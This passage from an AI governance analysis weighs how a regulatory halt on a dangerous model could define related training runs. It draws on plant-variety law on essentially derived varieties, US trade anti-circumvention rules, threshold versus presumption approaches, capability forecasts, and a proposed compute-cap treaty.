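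The twelve cases are also not representative. A company may train hundreds of small students for every frontier run it restarts, so in practice B and C would wrongly stop many more small runs than the table suggests. Quick tests for small models would therefore reduce this problem more than further refining the wording of B or C would.

### Derived varieties in plant law

Plant breeders had a similar drafting problem. A breeder can spend years on a new variety, and a rival can then change one trait and sell the result as its own. The International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV) administers the UPOV Convention, a treaty on breeders' rights. The treaty's 1991 revision extends a breeder's right in a protected variety to any variety "essentially derived" from it, so the rival needs the first breeder's permission to sell one.

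A derived variety must meet three conditions. First, it comes predominantly from the initial variety, directly or through another derived variety, and keeps the essential characteristics that result from the initial variety's genes. Second, it is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety. Third, it matches the initial variety in those essential characteristics, except for differences caused by the act of derivation.

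UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023) uses "predominantly derived" to mean that a new variety keeps almost the whole genome of the variety it was derived from. A variety with a single parent, such as a mutant or a gene-edited plant, automatically counts as predominantly derived. A variety with two or more parents can also count if the breeder repeatedly crossed it back to one of them. Each crop may have its own threshold of genetic similarity.

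High similarity alone does not prove that one plant variety derives from another. Plants from the same cross can be very alike, and breeders working separately from the same stock can produce nearly the same plant, but neither variety derives from the other. A restart is like repeating the original cross, so a halt modelled on plant law would not cover it, and neither does definition A.

Plant law does have a useful rule for chains, which is that a derived variety can't itself be an initial variety. If variety C is derived from B and B from A, the breeder of A has rights in C but the breeder of B doesn't. Applied to models, this rule would connect M, its siblings and its descendants to their shared pre-training run, instead of making M the root.

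The thresholds depend heavily on the method used to measure similarity. Slides on UPOV's website describe setting them from pairs of varieties whose family history is known. For maize, the International Seed Federation's guidelines (ISF 2014) set one threshold at 91% similarity, above which the second breeder has to show that its line is not derived. At 95%, similarity is a strong indication of derivation. Under an older type of genetic marker, the equivalent figures were 82% and 90%. ISF therefore recommends reviewing the thresholds every five years and storing a set of maize lines on which to recalibrate them. A regulator could recalibrate provenance tests in the same way by keeping a set of models whose descent it knows.

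Even with a threshold, two sides can measure the same plants and get different answers. *Essentially Derived Varieties* (Overdijk, 2013) describes a Dutch dispute over gypsophila, a cut flower. The breeder Danziger claimed that the variety Blancanieves derived from one of its own, and measured their similarity at 0.944 on a scale where 1 means identical. Astée Flowers, the defendant, measured 0.822. In 2009 the appeal court in The Hague found the type of DNA marker used open to objection, and 230 to 260 markers too few. It compared the plants' visible traits and found nine important differences in structure and flowers. The court held that a derived variety may differ from the original in only one or a few inherited traits, so Danziger lost.

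UPOV's 2023 notes set no such limit on the number of differences. The Dutch plant variety board (Raad voor plantenrassen) concludes in *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* that the change, made after four years of debate, gave initial varieties wider protection. APBREBES, a campaign group that took part in the drafting, complained in its *Summary of the negotiations in the Working Group on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2021) that the seed industry had great influence over the process. AI developers would have just as much reason to try to influence a definition of lineage.

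A 2026 judgment on mandarins shows that a breeder can prove descent and still lose. Mellor (2026) recounts in *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* that the University of California, Riverside produced Tang Gold, an essentially seedless mandarin, by irradiating budwood (cuttings for grafting) from the variety later named Nadorcott. In the end, the defendants did not appear to dispute that Tang Gold came from Nadorcott. But Mellor, a High Court judge in London, found that it was not essentially derived because it had lost two of Nadorcott's essential characteristics, its seeds and its viable pollen, according to the law firm HGF. Wolters Kluwer's *Too Seedless to Infringe?* reports that Nadorcott's owner has announced an appeal.

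A halt could use the same two steps with one change. A model would enter the lineage by descent and leave it only by losing the dangerous ability. If the halt treated other traits as essential too, a developer could free a model from the halt by changing a trait unrelated to the danger.

The incentives are different for AI models, though. The owner of a plant variety looks for descendants because it can charge for them, but M's developer would prefer that nobody found any, so a regulator would have to look. Plant law also recognises only one initial variety for each derived one, so it doesn't fit a merged model with two parents, and it has no equivalent of a student model trained on M's answers. A wrongly stopped developer may also never get its model, whereas a breeder who loses a case already has the plant and needs permission to sell it.

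### Altered and later products in trade law

American trade law has a rule against avoidance that covers new products as well as changed ones. An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on imports sold at unfairly low prices, and a countervailing duty offsets a foreign subsidy. Each duty order describes the goods it covers, so a manufacturer may try to escape the duty by redesigning the goods or finishing them in another country. Section 1677j of title 19 of the U.S. Code, *Prevention of circumvention of antidumping and countervailing duty orders* (2023), lets the Commerce Department extend an order to cover such goods.

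Two of the provisions deal with goods that a company assembles from covered parts, in the United States or another country. The department considers whether the assembly is minor, based on the investment, research, production process, facilities and value added. It also considers whether the companies involved are affiliated, how they source the parts, and whether shipments of parts rose after the original investigation began.

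Another provision covers goods "altered in form or appearance in minor respects". Goldberg, a judge at the Court of International Trade, described a case in which the Commerce Department decided that steel wire rod 4.75 to 5.00 millimetres in diameter was a minor alteration of the rod that an order covered. The manufacturer, Deacero, challenged the decision in court.

The rule on later-developed goods is the closest to a rule on restarts, because the new product need not contain anything from the old one. The department considers five factors:

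- whether the products have the same general physical characteristics
- whether buyers expect the same things from them
- whether they have the same ultimate use
- whether companies sell them through the same channels
- whether companies advertise and display them in a similar way

A manufacturer can avoid the rule by adding functions only if those functions are the product's main use and account for more than a significant proportion of its production cost.

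Most of these factors would work badly for models. Rival companies' chatbots have similar uses and advertising, and buyers expect much the same from them, so the five factors would be little help in judging danger. Value added is as poor a guide to danger as the amount of computation added to a model.

The conduct factors are more useful. If the developer moves a run to an affiliate, or an affiliate's chip use jumps soon after M's test, a regulator has good reason to look closer. The rule on added functions would also help, because a developer shouldn't be able to free a descendant of M from the halt by also teaching it to translate.

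The rules for a halt could include a second check from trade law. Before the Commerce Department extends an order to later-developed goods that involve a significant technological advance, it has to notify the International Trade Commission. The commission can advise on whether the extension fits its original finding that the imports harmed American industry. In a halt, a separate panel of testers could advise on whether a new run threatens the same harm as M.

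### A fixed line, a presumption or a ruling

A regulator can apply any of these definitions in three ways. It can draw a bright line, such as half of M's computation, and treat every run above it as covered. It can adopt a rebuttable presumption that a run above the line belongs to the lineage unless the developer proves otherwise. Or it can have an authority decide each case on all the facts.

| Method | Speed | Certainty | Room for avoidance |
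|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | Immediate | High | Large, because a developer can stop just short of the line |
| Rebuttable presumption | Immediate, with time afterwards for rebuttal | Fairly high, because a developer knows when it must justify a run | Moderate, because the line still decides who has to prove what |
| Case-by-case ruling | Months or longer | Low until the ruling | Small, if the authority has enough staff and information |

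The wire rod dispute shows the weakness of a fixed threshold. If the rule on restarts applies only above 2×10^26 operations, a developer can plan a run of 1.99×10^26, much as a manufacturer can make slightly thinner rod. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because a developer can plan a run just below the new one.

Fixed rules work much better for weights, because a training run either starts from one of M's checkpoints or doesn't. A halt should therefore apply definition A as a fixed rule, and decisions about which of these models to release should depend on tests rather than arguments about lineage.

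A presumption suits students and restarts, where the connection to M is a matter of degree. The regulator can stop the run on the first day, and the developer has the burden of proof. Plant law has a similar rule. Under UPOV's notes, the second breeder may have to explain its variety's breeding history if there is a strong sign of derivation. Euroseeds (2024), which represents European seed companies, supports this approach but warns against setting the similarity threshold too low, because breeders would then face more unjustified lawsuits and might hesitate to work with competitors' plants. This risk is another reason to limit the presumption against a restart to the developer, its group and the successors to M's recipe.

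Case-by-case rulings leave the least room for avoidance, but they can take too long. The Commerce Department's target for a circumvention inquiry is 300 days. By the earlier estimates, repeating M's training would take 51 to 203 days of computing, so a developer that could continue during an inquiry might finish a restart before the ruling. A slow ruling does less harm in trade law because, according to GW Thompson Law, the department can charge duties back to the start of the inquiry, even on goods that were properly outside the order when importers sold them. A regulator can order a developer to delete a finished model, but the developer would still know how to make it.

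Court rulings can be slower still. The English mandarin trial took only two days because the parties had agreed most of the facts, but related cases in Spain and South Africa were still running. Mellor noted that the people directly involved in the original events had died. Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020) found in *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?* that very few disputes over derived varieties had reached court, partly because the provisions are ambiguous, and that breeders had become more careful as a result. The seed federation advises its members to try conciliation or mediation first and then binding arbitration, according to seminar slides from UPOV (2013). Arbitration would suit a halt less well, because both companies in a private settlement might be happy for the training to continue.

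A regulator should therefore rule individually only on runs that fall just outside a line and show signs of avoidance, such as a sudden transfer to an affiliate. The run should stop during the inquiry, but the regulator should have a short deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which the run may resume under supervision. Without one, the regulator could extend the halt to almost any run by opening an inquiry and never finishing it.

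### Whether forecasts make descent unnecessary

The argument for D is also a serious objection to tracing descent at all, because if the regulator can forecast each run's result, it doesn't need to know where the model came from.

Forecasts of a model's abilities are least reliable before training starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have preferred limits based on ability. But they concluded in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A training record, however, can show a run's starting checkpoint and data sources on the first day.

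Descent also improves the forecast. Suppose a small trial run misses the dangerous ability half the time when the full run would have it, and never gives a false alarm. A developer runs one trial and finds nothing. If an unrelated run started with a 15% chance of crossing the trigger, the clean trial lowers it to

(0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85) = 8%.

If the run is a restart of M and starts with a 2/3 chance, the same result lowers that chance only to 50%. D's 10% limit would allow the unrelated run but block the restart. The regulator needs to know about M's recipe to tell the two apart, so D still depends on descent even though its text never mentions descent.

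The objection does expose a gap in definitions A, B and C. None of them covers a model larger than M that the developer trains from random weights with a new design, new data and none of M's outputs. The twelve cases include only a smaller model of this kind. A larger one could easily develop the ability that triggers a halt, but this new halt would start only after the model had that ability.

A regulator could close much of this gap by combining C with a limited version of D. Runs descended from M would stop by default. The developer's other runs at M's scale or above would require a forecast and tests during training. Forecasts would add protection, but the developer couldn't use an optimistic one to exempt a direct descendant of M.

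### A compute cap for everyone

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues avoids the question of ancestry by capping everyone's training. It prohibits runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which has a stricter limit of 10^23 operations.

M's total of 4×10^26 operations is 400 times the main cap, so a restart at M's scale would be illegal for anyone. The post-training limit would allow M only another 0.025% of its original computation, whereas the developer adds 37.5% in case 3. Inspectors would need to know a run's size and whether the model existed before the agreement, but not whose weights or recipe it used.

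The cap stops frontier training at every company, which a lineage-bound halt is meant to avoid. It also permits small runs that a halt on M would forbid, such as a licensee's light fine-tuning or, with approval, training a student model on M's answers. As drafted, the post-training limit appears to apply to each run separately, so a developer might ask to train M in ten runs of 9×10^22 operations each. Inspectors could refuse, but a rule against such splitting would have to count all the training on one set of weights together, which would already make it a simple ancestry rule.

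The draft's emergency powers raise the same question. If monitoring shows worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body can pause "a training run or class of training runs", but the article that grants this power doesn't define a class. To stop one dangerous model's relatives without stopping every approved run, the body would have to decide which runs count as relatives.
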